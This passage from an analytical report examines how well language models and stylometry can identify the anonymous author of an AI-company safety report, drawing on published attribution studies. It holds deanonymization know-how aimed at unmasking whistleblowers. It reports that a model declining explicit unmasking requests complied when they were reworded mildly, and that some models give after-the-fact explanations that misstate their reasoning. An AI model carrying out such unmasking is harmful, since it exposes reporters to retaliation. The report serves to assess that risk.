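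Pools of this size are realistic for an employer who has already narrowed the list of suspects using access logs. But these tests compared emails only with other emails, and some of the accuracy may come from subject matter rather than style. If the candidates were a trader and a lawyer, for example, an unsigned email about a gas contract would point towards the trader whatever its punctuation. More recently, Wen, Guo and Zhang (2024) reused emails by 174 Enron authors in *AIDBench* to test language models.

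### When the anonymous text and the known text differ in kind

Researchers compare methods on the same problems at PAN, a long-running series of competitions in text forensics. According to *Overview of the Cross-Domain Authorship Verification*, participants have had to choose an author from a list, decide whether two documents share an author, and disguise a document's style. Some of the verification tasks are harder because they pair texts on different topics or in different genres. A method might correctly match two documents by one person only because both are about football. If one is about football and the other about tax, or one is an essay and the other an email, the method has to rely on writing habits that appear in both.

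Many writing habits don't carry over from one platform to another. Overdorf and Greenstadt collected writing by people who used both Twitter and a blog, or both Twitter and Reddit, and cut it into samples of about 500 words, close to the length of the incident report. They tested pools of 10 to 50 authors. Accuracy averaged 83.5 per cent when the known and anonymous samples came from the same platform, but only 34.3 per cent when they came from different platforms.

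They also measured how far each person's style shifted, and found that the average author's blog posts and tweets were almost four times as far apart as two batches of the same author's blog posts. Tweets from a phone and from a desktop computer differed much less, so the kind of text mattered more than the device. Neither restricting the analysis to function words nor dropping the features that shifted most between platforms solved the problem. Dropping those features cut accuracy from 38 to 31 per cent among ten authors, apparently because they were also the most useful for telling people apart.

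Overdorf and Greenstadt open their paper with an employee who leaks incriminating information and an employer who tries to trace the leak through her emails. For an employer comparing the engineer's incident report with staff chat messages, their cross-platform figure is a better guide than the Enron results, because reports use full sentences and a formal tone while chat is clipped and full of abbreviations. This difference could even lead the employer to the wrong person. If words like "which" are more common in formal reports than in chat, the report will tend to look closest to whoever writes the most formal chat messages, even if someone else wrote it. Alipoormolabashi, Patel and Balasubramanian (2025), in *Quantifying Misattribution Unfairness in Authorship Attribution*, warn that merely being considered a possible author can bring someone unwelcome scrutiny.

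An employer can reduce the problem by comparing the anonymous report with design documents and signed incident reports, which resemble it more than chat does. Overdorf and Greenstadt found that training on texts of the same kind as the anonymous one, written by people who were not suspects, also helped because these texts show how the format changes everyone's writing. With this and other adjustments, accuracy across platforms rose to as much as 70 per cent.

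### Style embeddings and one model per author

In all these methods a person decides what to count. By the early 2020s researchers were also training neural networks to find useful features themselves. A well-known example from 2021 is LUAR (Learning Universal Authorship Representations), which converts a group of texts into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Training adjusts the network so that texts by the same person produce similar lists and texts by different people produce different ones. An investigator can then rank candidates by how close their embeddings are to that of the anonymous text, and can add a new employee without retraining the network.

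The numbers in an embedding have no individual meaning, so the investigator can't point to a "whilst" or a misplaced space as the reason for a match. People also tend to return to the same subjects, so such a network can learn to recognise topics unless its developers choose training texts that prevent this. Embeddings built for ordinary search are even less suitable because, as Wen and colleagues note, they tend to capture what a text means more than how its author writes.

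Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025), at Dartmouth College, used models closer to those behind chatbots. In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, they trained a separate small language model from scratch for each of eight novelists, including Jane Austen and Mark Twain, using only that novelist's prose. The models used the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. A language model predicts the next token in a text, so the researchers measured each model's prediction errors on a book it had not been trained on. They attributed the book to the novelist whose model made the smallest errors. They repeated the experiment ten times with different selections of text, and the attribution was correct every time.

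The method also attributed the fifteenth *Oz* book, first published under L. Frank Baum's name, to Ruth Plumly Thompson, as earlier stylometric work had. It also distinguished between the two writers on books set outside Oz, which suggests that the models had learned more than the setting.

To find out what the models relied on, Stropkay and colleagues hid part of the text and retrained the models. The models reliably picked up author-specific patterns for six of the eight novelists with function words hidden, five with content words hidden, and three with only parts of speech left. The perfect score therefore came from both style and content.

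It also took a lot of text. Each model trained on 643,041 tokens, roughly half a million words, and the test text was a whole book. Few employees have written that much at work, and the incident report is about as long as two pages of a novel. Stropkay and colleagues add that training one model per person may become too expensive with hundreds of candidates, and that they did not test systematically across genres. A commercial chatbot has already learned from the writing of a great many people, so a manager can skip this training and give it the report with a few messages from each suspect.

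## Experiments in which a language model compares a text with known candidates

Since 2024, researchers have given language models a list of possible authors and samples of their writing, the kind of material an employer holds. The lists ranged from two people to about 89,000. The models did far better than chance, but much of their success came from what the texts were about rather than how they were written. Only one of the collections of texts, the Enron emails, came from inside a company.

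### Early tests with small pools

*Can Large Language Models Identify Authorship?* (Huang, Chen and Shu, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on blog posts and emails, with at most a few dozen candidates. Neither model was trained for the task, yet on some of the data they matched or beat classifiers that researchers had trained for it using BERT, an earlier kind of language model. Directing the models' attention to linguistic features improved their results. But Wen and colleagues pointed out that these tests left out the hard cases, in which one author writes on two topics or two authors write on the same topic.

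Wen and colleagues included such cases in AIDBench, their set of authorship tests. The verification test used pairs of opinion articles from the *Guardian*. Matching pairs were by the same author on different topics, and non-matching pairs were by different authors on the same topic. When half of the 200 pairs matched, GPT-4-turbo found 51 per cent of the matches, and 74 per cent of the pairs it declared matches were correct. When only a quarter of the pairs matched, it found about the same share of them, but only 46 per cent of the pairs it declared matches were correct. Another model, Baichuan2, declared almost every pair a match. A compliance officer who compares one report with the messages of 50 colleagues has at most one true match in 50, so false matches would be a much bigger problem than in these tests.

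Wen and colleagues also mixed abstracts by two, five or ten machine-learning researchers, set one aside as the anonymous text, and had models pick out others by the same person. With five authors and 50 abstracts, GPT-4-turbo's first choice was right 70 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for guessing. When it was instructed to ignore the topic and look at style, its score fell to 53 per cent. Topic probably helped, but each figure comes from only ten groups of authors, and on blog posts the same instruction slightly raised the score. The instruction is also a weak control, because nobody can check whether the model followed it.

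These models did much worse with more candidates. *Sui Generis* (Gorovaia, Schmidt and Yamshchikov, 2024) tested GPT-4o on 250-word fragments of Latin texts, less than half the length of the engineer's incident report. GPT-4o chose the right author 64 per cent of the time with five candidates, 30 per cent with ten and 18 per cent with 22. A specialised Latin language model did better with 22 candidates, choosing correctly 39 per cent of the time.

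### Tournaments among thousands of texts

A model cannot carefully compare thousands of texts at once, so in *De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution*, Lirui Zhang and Huishuai Zhang (2026) used a knockout tournament, which they call DAS.

A program first converts every text into an embedding and keeps those closest to the anonymous text, 2,000 in the main test. It shuffles these into groups of ten, and a language model picks the two texts in each group that it rates as most likely to be by the anonymous author. The selected texts go into new groups and the process repeats, reducing the 2,000 texts to 400, then 80, then 16.

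A text earns points each time the model picks it, and each round is worth five times as much as the one before. The program runs the tournament five times with different groupings and adds up the points, so a text that the model wrongly rejects in one run can still finish near the top. Each run cost about a dollar and took two to three minutes.

The main test used 147,367 anonymous peer reviews from ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Outsiders can't see who wrote them, so nine reviewers submitted a total of 25 of their own reviews and checked whether DAS had found others they had written. For seven of the 25 (28 per cent), the top five results included another review by the same person, and for 11 (44 per cent), the top 20 did. Random choice would succeed 0.03 and 0.13 per cent of the time, respectively. Because the sample is so small, the true rates could be quite different.

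A success in this test also did not name anyone, since it only linked one anonymous review to another.

DAS did better on two older collections. Among 15,000 posts by 1,500 bloggers, the top five included another post by the same author 74 per cent of the time, and the top 20 did so 94 per cent of the time. Among 8,700 emails by 174 Enron employees, the figures were 74 and 88 per cent. Much of this accuracy came from repeated elimination, since the top-five figure for blogs fell to 40 per cent with a single round of comparisons.

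The Enron test was easier than it sounds, although its result looks like the best evidence of what an employer could do. Each employee had 49 other emails in the pool, and finding any one of them counted as a success. By the researchers' formula for guessing, a random list of 20 emails would succeed about 11 per cent of the time, compared with about 1 per cent for the blogs. Wen and colleagues, who also prepared a set of 8,700 Enron emails, found that some still contained the identities of senders and recipients. The DAS instructions pointed the model to greetings and sign-offs, which often contain names but are usually missing from a report typed into a hotline form.

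Tournaments can also match code to the programmer who wrote it. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), a review of the field, describes one that picked the right programmer out of hundreds about two-thirds of the time, with only one known sample from each. A red-team contractor who attaches a script to a finding may therefore give an investigator a second text to match.

### Measured style features and an author database

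In *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, Boyang Zhang and Yang Zhang (2026) combined a language model with older stylometry. They tested GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, on news articles. When they simply had it compare two articles, it did no better than chance at first. It kept describing large differences in style even when both articles used the same formal register.

In the SALA method, a program first calculates stylistic features such as sentence length, variety of vocabulary, punctuation and the number of function words. The language model then adds ratings of tone and a short description of the style, and uses all of this to estimate how likely the two articles are to have the same author.

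In one test of SALA, a target journalist had written half of the articles and other people had written the rest. The researchers scored SALA by F1, which combines precision and recall into one number with a maximum of 1. Without a database, SALA had to collect each journalist's earlier articles by web search, used at most ten of them, and scored 0.645. With a database of up to 500 articles per journalist, which it condensed into a single profile, it scored 0.827.

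Most of that gain came from having more articles, since the database version scored 0.674 with ten per journalist. The benefit levelled off at about 300. Adding targets made the task much harder, because the system then had to identify which one had written each article. With the full database, the score fell to 0.595 for three targets and 0.363 for ten.

Even the best score is modest evidence against any one person. If precision and recall were both 0.827, a match would be about five times as likely for the true author as for another journalist. That would raise one person's probability from 2 per cent to about 9 per cent among 50 equally likely colleagues, and from 17 per cent to about 49 per cent among the six people who opened Tuesday's results.

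The researchers also ran SALA without a list of targets, so it had to propose 20 candidates itself. Without the database, the right journalist was among the 20 only 1.2 per cent of the time, and SALA's final choice was never right. With the database, the right journalist made the list 78.1 per cent of the time, but the final choice was right for only 7.8 per cent of articles. Even when the right journalist was on the list, SALA's style comparison was so weak that it picked that person only 12.5 per cent of the time.

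An employer's staff list and message archive already amount to such a database. A chatbot's safeguards would not necessarily stop the employer from using it to look for an author. The researchers found that the model typically refused only explicit requests to unmask an author, and often carried out the same task when the request was worded more mildly.

### Matching people by the facts they reveal

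Lermen and colleagues matched whole online accounts instead of single texts. Their method has four stages:

1. **Extract.** A language model reads a person's posts and summarises the facts that could help identify them, such as their profession, city and interests.
2. **Search.** A program turns the summaries into embeddings and finds the candidates whose summaries are most similar.
3. **Reason.** A language model compares the anonymous person with this shortlist and selects the best match. In some tests a stronger model then checks the selection.
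4. **Calibrate.** The system scores its confidence in each match and gives an answer only above a chosen threshold.

In one test, researchers started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and searched for the same people among about 89,000 users of Hacker News, a technology forum. The researchers knew the correct matches because all 987 people had publicly linked their two accounts. Before searching, they removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the forum accounts.

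At 99 per cent precision, the full method found 45.1 per cent of the accounts. Search without the reasoning stage found 4.4 per cent. An older method, which compares lists of attributes such as employers, schools and programming languages, found 0.1 per cent. The exact figure for the full method is uncertain, because the paper's analysis of pool size gives only 33 per cent at the same precision and with the same 89,000 users. Both figures are far above the older method's.

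The next table shows recall at 90 per cent precision.

| Hacker News users in the pool | Search alone | Search and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 90% |
| 100 | 74% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 48% | 68% |
| 10,000 | 40% | 63% |
| 89,000 | 27% | 55% |

The full method's score fell by about nine percentage points with each tenfold increase in the pool. GPT-4o's score on Latin fell much faster, from 64 to 18 per cent as the pool grew from five authors to 22. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but a forum account can contain years of posts about someone's jobs and interests, while a 250-word fragment of Latin contains very little about its author.

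In another test, Lermen and colleagues split the comments of each of 5,000 Reddit users into an earlier and a later part, a year apart, and searched for each later part among 10,000 candidates. They correctly matched 67.3 per cent of users at 90 per cent precision and 38.4 per cent at 99 per cent precision. The system achieved this by ranking thousands of proposed matches against one another, which would not help someone investigating a single report. Without that ranking, it matched 47.8 per cent of users at 90 per cent precision.

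Lermen and colleagues name content as their primary signal, and their Reddit procedure removed much of the style. The summaries listed traits such as city, profession, hobbies and political views. The researchers told the model to leave out common descriptions of style, such as a sarcastic or informal tone, and the matching stages did not use the original sentences. The results are therefore weak evidence that punctuation or function words identify people, but much stronger evidence that rewording a text offers little protection if the same facts remain.

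A writer is easier to identify when more of the same facts appear in both texts. In a third test, with 9,781 Reddit users, the researchers used only people's opinions about films. At 90 per cent precision, they matched 3.1 per cent of users who had discussed one film in both sets of comments, and 48.1 per cent of those who had discussed ten or more. A report about one well-known project may be similarly hard to match. If the engineer also mentions a rejected test plan, a dispute with a vendor and a meeting in March, the investigator can look for someone whose messages mention all of them.

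People who link their accounts publicly may also reveal more about themselves than people who want to stay anonymous. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their recall figures may be too high for this reason.

### Double-blind papers and peer reviews

In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (August 2026) gave models the title and abstract of a scientific paper and the names of five researchers, one of whom was an author of the paper. The papers came out after the models were trained. The models saw no other writing by the five, so they had to rely on what they had learned about each person's research.

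Qwen2.5-72B ranked the true author first 68.5 per cent of the time when the four wrong names came from a broad pool of researchers, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. Its accuracy was 42.3 per cent when the four wrong names came from the same field. Llama 3 70B scored 40.4 per cent on the same-field test and 37 per cent when the wrong names came from a second database, which gave closer matches in topic. The models were about as good at identifying junior authors as senior ones, so fame alone doesn't explain the result.

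Twenty graduate researchers also tried the same-field test and were right 11 per cent of the time. Random guessing would have scored 20 per cent, so the human result is a poor baseline for the nearly fourfold advantage that Gloire and Mitra report for the model. The drop in the models' accuracy from mixed fields to a single field is more informative for an employer, because members of a team usually work on the same subjects.

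Wang and Luo (2026), in *ECHO*, published in October, studied a problem closer to an employer's. Many conferences require people who submit papers to review other people's, and they tested whether an anonymous review could reveal which submission was the reviewer's own. They took 298 signed reviews from F1000, a scientific publishing platform, and removed the names. Each review typically had 414 candidate submissions from the same broad research area, each with its title, abstract and authors' reply to their own reviewers.

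Their method calculates 46 measures of similarity, most of them based on content, and keeps the 20 best candidates. A language model then compares the review with each candidate and scores how likely it is that the same researcher wrote both. With GPT-6 Luna, the cheaper of the two OpenAI models they used, the right submission came first for 34.6 per cent of reviews and in the top ten for 63.4 per cent, compared with 0.5 and 5.3 per cent for guessing. With the stronger GPT-6 Astra, the right submission came first for 56.4 per cent of reviews.

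That improvement came entirely from using a better model on the same shortlists. Most of the earlier experiments used models that are at least one generation old, so their results probably understate what a current model could do with the same texts.

The shortlists became the main limit, because a third of them left out the right submission and no model could then find it. Wang and Luo therefore had GPT-6 Astra read every candidate for 20 of the reviews. It put the right submission in the top ten for 19 of them, compared with 16 when it read only the shortlists. This cost about $11 per review instead of about 50 cents, which is still little for someone investigating a single report. Claude Opus 5.5 declined about 9 per cent of the comparisons, and the OpenAI models declined none.

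Wang and Luo also measured content and style separately. Content supplied an average of 1.12 bits of information about the right submission, and style supplied 0.43. The style figure includes some content, because one of its two measures used the original wording. To separate style from content more cleanly, they replaced about half the words with placeholders, including every noun, adjective and number, and compared what remained, such as function words, punctuation and sentence length. The right submission was then in the top ten 19.5 per cent of the time, nearly four times the rate for guessing. LUAR, the neural network trained to recognise authors, lost most of its accuracy on these masked texts, so much of its earlier accuracy probably came from matching topics.

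### How well the results carry over to a pool of colleagues

A large pool of candidates would not by itself protect an employee. The line that Lermen and colleagues fitted to their Hacker News results gives a recall of about 83 per cent for a pool of 50 and 66 per cent for 5,000, both at 90 per cent precision. An employer should expect lower recall from one anonymous report, because the forum accounts contained far more biographical detail, and facts like employer, city and profession, which can separate strangers on a forum, do not separate colleagues in the same office.

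Wang and Luo's experiment is a closer guide to cases with a detailed report and a few hundred staff. Their candidates worked in related areas, and the anonymous and known texts were of different kinds, as a hotline report and a design document would be. An employer would usually have much more writing from each person, which should help, as it did with SALA, but shared projects, templates and editing would make colleagues harder to tell apart. A current model could plausibly put the writer of a detailed incident report on a shortlist of ten in many cases, but its first choice would be wrong too often to count as an identification.

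An employer with 5,000 staff would probably start with a search to narrow the candidates, which could exclude the true author before any model compared the writing. It could also skip the search and compare the report with one sample from each person. That would cost around $120 at the price Wang and Luo paid for GPT-6 Astra, about 2.4 cents per comparison.

In a pool of 50 close colleagues, style could help distinguish two people who know the same facts, but the masked test suggests it would help only sometimes.

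A content search may also point to the wrong colleague. If the engineer had never mentioned Tuesday's run in a message, a teammate who had complained about it for weeks would probably rank higher.

DAS and the method from Wang and Luo also always rank some candidate first, and nearly all these experiments guaranteed that the true author was in the initial pool. Their results therefore don't show how often such a method would point to an employee when an outsider wrote the report.

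The employer's archive matters most for identifying employees who have never published anything. According to *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), a model with no reference texts usually does badly on writers it doesn't already know. With the archive, the model can compare the report with samples of each employee's writing instead.

The survey answer is outside the range of all these tests. It has 13 words, while even the blog posts in AIDBench averaged 116.

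## Experiments in which a language model names the author from one text alone

A model may have learned a person's writing style from their published work during training. An investigator then needs only the anonymous text. In *Frontier models need only one text*, which Atrey Desai and colleagues released on 24 November 2026, the best model named the author of about half of 15,136 unpublished peer reviews. It almost never named a writer whose style it had not already learned.

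### Texts the models are unlikely to have memorised

The researchers gave each model a single text and asked who wrote it. The model had no web access or other tools, no list of candidates and no samples of anyone's writing, so the task was open-set attribution. The instructions discouraged abstaining by requiring a best guess even when the model was unsure. The model also had to state its confidence and list its evidence.

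The researchers collected 18,677 texts that were either private or very recent, because a model could attribute a famous passage to Dickens from memorised text rather than from his style. The largest set is reviews by 3,342 people for ICML 2020, a major machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names ever became public. One of the researchers, Hal Daumé III, had co-chaired the conference programme and had ethics approval to study the reviews. He ran that part alone and sent the companies behind the models only the text. A second private set contains 398 reviews from six people, four of whom worked on the study.

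The public texts were 1,559 reviews from journals that name their reviewers, 1,258 Reddit comments of at least 200 words, 206 stories and novel excerpts, and 120 papers on computational linguistics. All of them appeared after 22 September 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, so that model cannot have seen them in training. This is less certain for Claude Fable 5.2, which came out about ten days after the collection ended. Its stated knowledge cutoff is June 2026, but such cutoffs usually cover only the first and longest stage of training. Memorisation is still unlikely to explain its results, because it did better on the private reviews than on the public comments and stories.

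The researchers removed bylines, biographies and reviewers' names, but left most citations in place, including reviewers' citations of their own work. They also kept account details away from the models after a coding tool, in an early run, quoted its user's email address while attributing a text that user had written. An employee who pastes their own report into a chatbot to see whether it can identify them could get a misleading answer in the same way.

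### How often each model was right

The table shows the percentage of texts for which each model named the author. Fable and Opus are Anthropic's models, Carbon and Argon are versions of Google's Gemini 4, and Sol is OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is the only one whose weights anyone can download.

| Texts | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Carbon | Argon | Sol | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
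| ICML 2020 reviews | 55.4 | 48.8 | not tested | 37.7 | 22.3 | 5.4 |
| Other private reviews | 56.0 | 41.2 | 40.3 | 40.7 | 9.3 | 2.5 |
| Public reviews | 21.4 | 15.2 | 18.8 | 16.9 | 13.0 | 5.7 |
| Papers | 46.2 | 34.7 | 31.9 | 31.7 | 22.5 | 7.6 |
| Stories | 32.0 | 19.9 | 19.7 | 18.7 | 22.8 | 2.4 |
| Reddit comments | 31.1 | 16.8 | 12.0 | 10.0 | 5.2 | 5.3 |

The scoring differs slightly between rows. For the ICML reviews, the researchers accepted an abbreviated first name or a missing middle name; Fable 5.2 would have scored 50.1 per cent if they had required an exact match. For papers, naming any one of the co-authors counted as success. About half of the public reviews appear to be AI-written, and Fable 5.2 scored 39.3 per cent on the rest. On the 90 reviews from *Nature* journals, whose reviewers include prominent experts, it scored 78 per cent.

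Peer reviews are the most similar of these texts to safety reports. In both, a specialist writes frank technical criticism for a small readership and expects some protection. But most ICML reviewers are published researchers, and many employees of an AI company are not. This difference matters a lot. Among the six people who contributed private reviews, Opus 5.5 identified the two most senior from 66 per cent of their ordinary reviews, but the other four from only 23 per cent of theirs.

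The share of texts a model attributes correctly can also overstate the share of people at risk. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 31 per cent of Reddit comments but identified only 26 per cent of the 860 users even once, because the users who supplied the most comments were also easier to recognise.

Fable 5.2 named nearly twice as many Reddit commenters as Opus 5.5, which is only seven weeks older. The researchers let Fable 5.2 reason longer, but that explains little of the gap. In a smaller test on Reddit accounts that Opus 5.5 had at least a little information about, the same increase in reasoning effort raised Opus 5.5's accuracy only from 55.5 to 56.0 per cent.

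### What a model's stated confidence is worth

Even Fable 5.2 named the wrong person, or nobody, for most of the public texts. Its stated confidence was a good guide to which answers an investigator should believe. The next table covers all the public texts together.

| Model | Answers with confidence of 25% or more | Share of those that were right | Wrong answers with confidence of 80% or more, as a share of all answers |
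|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 25% | 87% | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | 18% | 76% | 0.4% |
| Carbon | 29% | 53% | 3.1% |
| Argon | 27% | 53% | 3.3% |
| Sol | 16% | 52% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek | 72% | 7% | 5.1% |

Fable 5.2 was underconfident. Its stated confidence averaged 17 per cent, but 27 per cent of its answers were right. If an investigator gave it 1,000 texts like these and kept only the answers with a stated confidence of at least 25 per cent, about 250 names would remain. Of these, 217 would be right and 33 wrong, so precision would be 87 per cent and recall about 22 per cent. The 750 discarded answers would include only about 53 more correct names. DeepSeek was overconfident, with an average confidence of 43 per cent and an accuracy of 5 per cent, so a manager who trusted its stated confidence would mostly accuse the wrong people.

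The 87 per cent figure also depends on who wrote the texts. Many of these writers were familiar to the model, and precision falls when fewer of the possible authors are familiar. In the example, Fable 5.2 gave confident but wrong answers for 33 of 1,000 texts. If it made such mistakes equally often on reports by employees unfamiliar to it, 1,000 reports would yield about 33 confident names, nearly all of them wrong. The researchers did not publish a separate error rate for confident answers about unfamiliar writers, so the accuracy of this estimate is unknown.

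Asking the model the same question several times is a less reliable check. The researchers ran Fable 5.2 five times on 1,240 Reddit comments, and overall accuracy stayed between 29.9 and 31.1 per cent. The model gave the same answer all five times for 404 comments, and that answer was right for 310 of them and wrong for 94.

### Familiar and unfamiliar writers

To find out whom the models could recognise, the researchers gave them only a person's name or username, asked them to rate how well they knew that person from 0 to 3, and averaged two ratings for each name. On the ICML reviews, Fable 5.2 named none of the reviewers it rated 0 and was right about 76 per cent of the reviews by people it rated 3. Opus 5.5 and Argon identified the writers of 1 to 4 per cent of texts by people they rated 0 and about 60 per cent of those by people they rated 3.

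The familiarity ratings predicted successful identification better than more obvious measures of visibility did. In pairs of Reddit accounts where Opus 5.5 could identify only one, the identifiable account had the higher familiarity rating 89 per cent of the time and was the more active account 78 per cent of the time. Among ICML reviewers, the number of papers and citations was only weakly related to how often Fable 5.2 named them. A somewhat better predictor was how often a reviewer's name appeared near the name of a machine-learning conference in a large public collection of training text. A heavily cited scientist is therefore not necessarily easier to identify than a junior colleague who posts a lot.

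On Reddit, Fable 5.2 still identified more active users more often. The researchers counted each user's posts and comments over a year in the forum where the test comment appeared. The model identified 2 per cent of comments by users with no activity there, 13 per cent for those with up to 50 posts, 54 per cent for those with 201 to 500, and 69 per cent for those with more than 500. It named the writer of 79 per cent of comments in a forum for C++ programmers, compared with 13 per cent in one for questions about anthropology. The researchers suspect that AI companies may train more heavily on programming forums. The right answer on Reddit was a username, so someone who writes only under a pseudonym can be recognisable too, although connecting the pseudonym to a real person takes a further step.

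Safety researchers are unusually exposed because many publish papers, keep blogs and argue for years on public forums under their own names, often about the same risks they might report anonymously. If one of them wrote the incident report, an outsider would have a realistic chance of identifying them from the text alone. An outsider probably couldn't identify an engineer who has never published anything, but an employer with an archive of staff messages might.

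It is harder to judge whether a model could identify the contractor from the red-team finding. Most of its two pages are transcripts of a model's output, which leaves less of the contractor's own prose to recognise. But some red-teamers publish their techniques, and a model trained on descriptions of a distinctive attack might connect it with the person known for it.

Writers can estimate their own exposure by asking a model to rate how familiar their name is. A low rating offers some reassurance but doesn't guarantee anonymity. Opus 5.5 named the reviewer for six of 16 reviews in *Nature* journals whose writers it had rated as unfamiliar. The rating also applies to only one model, and the next may have trained on more of the same person's writing. Deleting old posts does not remove what a model has already learned from them.

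### Longer reasoning and longer texts

Most current models can use more or less computation to reason before they answer. The researchers varied the amount of computation for 442 comments from 216 Reddit accounts. The table shows the percentage of the time that Fable 5.2 named the right account.

| Familiarity with the account | Low effort | Medium | High | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
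| A little familiar | 8 | 7 | 18 | 38 |
| Moderately familiar | 70 | 72 | 71 | 85 |
| Very familiar | 88 | 90 | 90 | 89 |

Extra effort made no difference for the best-known accounts, which Fable 5.2 already recognised about nine times in ten. It helped most with accounts that were only slightly familiar to the model. That row covers only 19 accounts, so its figures are rough, but Opus 5.5 and Argon also gained most on accounts that were slightly familiar to them. The main results for Fable 5.2 come from high rather than maximum effort, so they may understate the risk to someone with a modest public record, such as an engineer who has written a few blog posts.

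Longer texts were easier to attribute. Fable 5.2 identified the writer of about 14 per cent of stories under 500 words and 43 per cent of those over 4,000, although each group had only about 30 stories. Among the private reviews, it named the writer of 68 per cent of ordinary reviews but only 31 per cent of meta-reviews, the much shorter texts in which a senior reviewer sums up the other reviews and recommends a decision. Length may not fully explain the difference between the two kinds of review, because all the meta-reviews came from two people, and a meta-review repeats other people's points and so contains less of the writer's own thinking.

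The 600-word incident report is well within the range of lengths the researchers tested. The 13-word survey answer is below that range, since even the Reddit comments had at least 200 words.

### How much the models relied on style

A correct name does not show whether the model relied on style or content, and often it could have used both. For example, Fable 5.2 correctly named a reviewer for *Nature Sustainability*, with 27 per cent confidence. Its explanation cited the content of the review, in which the reviewer called themselves primarily a wellbeing researcher and gave a specialist opinion about economic growth and wellbeing. It also cited British spelling and slightly non-native syntax.

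The researchers tried to measure how well a model could identify authors from topic alone. They took 34 recent papers that a commercial detector classed as human-written and gave Opus 5.5 different amounts of information about each. With five keywords about the topic, it named one of the authors for four papers (12 per cent). With the title and abstract, it did so for 18 (53 per cent), and with the full text, for 26 (76 per cent).

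The last 23 percentage points don't measure the contribution of style alone, because the full text also adds facts, including the methods and data that a group favours and the earlier work it cites. The question changed too. Opus 5.5 had to name two researchers who work on the problem when given keywords or an abstract, but two likely authors when given the full text. The gap is also only eight papers. The test does show that a model can often identify authors by knowing who works on a subject, if the description is detailed enough.

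Opus 5.5 named the writer of a peer review 28 per cent of the time when it had the review itself, but only 2 per cent of the time when it had just the title and abstract of the paper under review. Many people are qualified to review any given paper, so the useful evidence must be in what the reviewer wrote. That includes the review's content as well as its style, for example the objections the reviewer raised and the work they thought the paper should have cited. Similarly, an outsider would probably learn very little about the engineer from the incident report's topic, but might learn more from a characteristic objection to the company's testing methods.

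Self-citation is the most obvious content cue. Of the 1,559 public reviews, 106 cited the reviewer's own work, usually with the reviewer's name in the citation. Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewer in 80 per cent of these and 17 per cent of the rest. Those 106 reviews, 7 per cent of the total, produced about a quarter of its correct answers. An incident report seldom has a bibliography, but a red-team finding may well refer to an earlier write-up by the same person. Deleting that reference removes one strong clue, but a model can sometimes name the writer without it, as Fable 5.2 did for 17 per cent of the reviews with no self-citation.

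The researchers also sorted the explanations that Fable 5.2 gave for its guesses on 5,000 ICML reviews. When an explanation mentioned the form or layout of the review, the name was less likely to be right, with a correlation of −0.36. Names were more often right when the explanation mentioned earlier research or the reviewer's technical reasoning. This fits the idea that the model relied largely on content, but it is weak evidence against style, because layout is only one part of style and conference forms impose much of the layout. The model may also describe the format when it finds no better clues to who wrote a review.

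A more basic problem with this evidence is that a model's explanation need not match the process that produced its answer. According to SFist's *Writer discovers Claude Opus can identify her from 125 words* (2026), the writer Kelsey Piper found such explanations often mistaken and suspected that the models made them up afterwards. In a separate check on other models' explanations of the ICML reviews, Argon searched the web and found support for 96 per cent of the claims it could assess. But even a true claim about a researcher may have played no part in the model's choice of that researcher.

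None of these tests removes the content while keeping the style, which Wang and Luo tried to do by masking words. The researchers also ran no topic or self-citation test on the ICML reviews, because they would have needed to amend their ethics approval. The ICML result is the study's most striking, but it is also the one where it is least clear how much style and content each contributed. Rewriting the other texts with AI lowered accuracy, but not to zero, which is what one would expect if both style and content helped identify the author.

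### When models refuse

Developers could reduce the risk by training their models to decline such requests, which models now rarely do. The two Claude models refused most often, but still for fewer than 2 per cent of texts sent through the API, the interface programmers use to send requests directly to a model. Fable 5.2 named nobody for 6.9 per cent of texts, counting both refusals and answers that said only that the author was anonymous.

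The same model refused far more often through Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers. There it gave no answer for 323 of the 1,258 Reddit comments, compared with 14 through the API. When given identical instructions for 500 comments, it refused 199 through Claude Code and 16 through the API. The most common reason it gave was that naming the wrong person could cause harm. The researchers had replaced Claude Code's standing instructions with their own and switched off its tools, so the cause of the difference is unclear. They did not test ordinary chat apps, which a compliance officer would be more likely to use.

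The size of the difference suggests that Anthropic could make refusals much more common. The researchers told Anthropic and OpenAI about their findings before publishing. Refusals would protect reporters less against someone who runs an open-weight model, since users can alter such a model to make it comply. But the one open-weight model in the study was by far the worst at naming people.

### Wrong names and where they fall

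Earlier studies had found that models recognise famous writers and make up answers for the rest. Adewumi, Habib and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limitations of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, cut ten popular classic books into 400-word passages and asked three small open models who wrote them. The best, Mixtral 8x7B, was right 74 per cent of the time on average. It named the right author for every passage they checked by Jane Austen and Charles Dickens. Of 486 passages from three novels by Tobias Smollett, an eighteenth-century writer less well known today, it attributed 87 to him and 381 to someone else.

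Adewumi and colleagues proposed a score for this failure, which they call the Simple Hallucination Index:

SHI = o / (o + u) × (1 − c / t)

Here o is the number of wrong names, u the number of passages for which the model gave no name, c the number of right names and t the total number of passages. The score runs from 0 to 1, and it is high when a model is often wrong and seldom declines to give a name. For Smollett's *Roderick Random*, Mixtral gave 141 wrong names, 4 non-answers and 17 right names, so its score was 141/145 × (1 − 17/162), or 0.87. Gemma-7B did not identify Smollett in any passage, but its score on the same novel was lower, and therefore better, at 0.54, because it gave no name for nearly half of the passages. With an anonymous safety report, a wrong name could lead to an accusation against an innocent colleague, which a non-answer would not.

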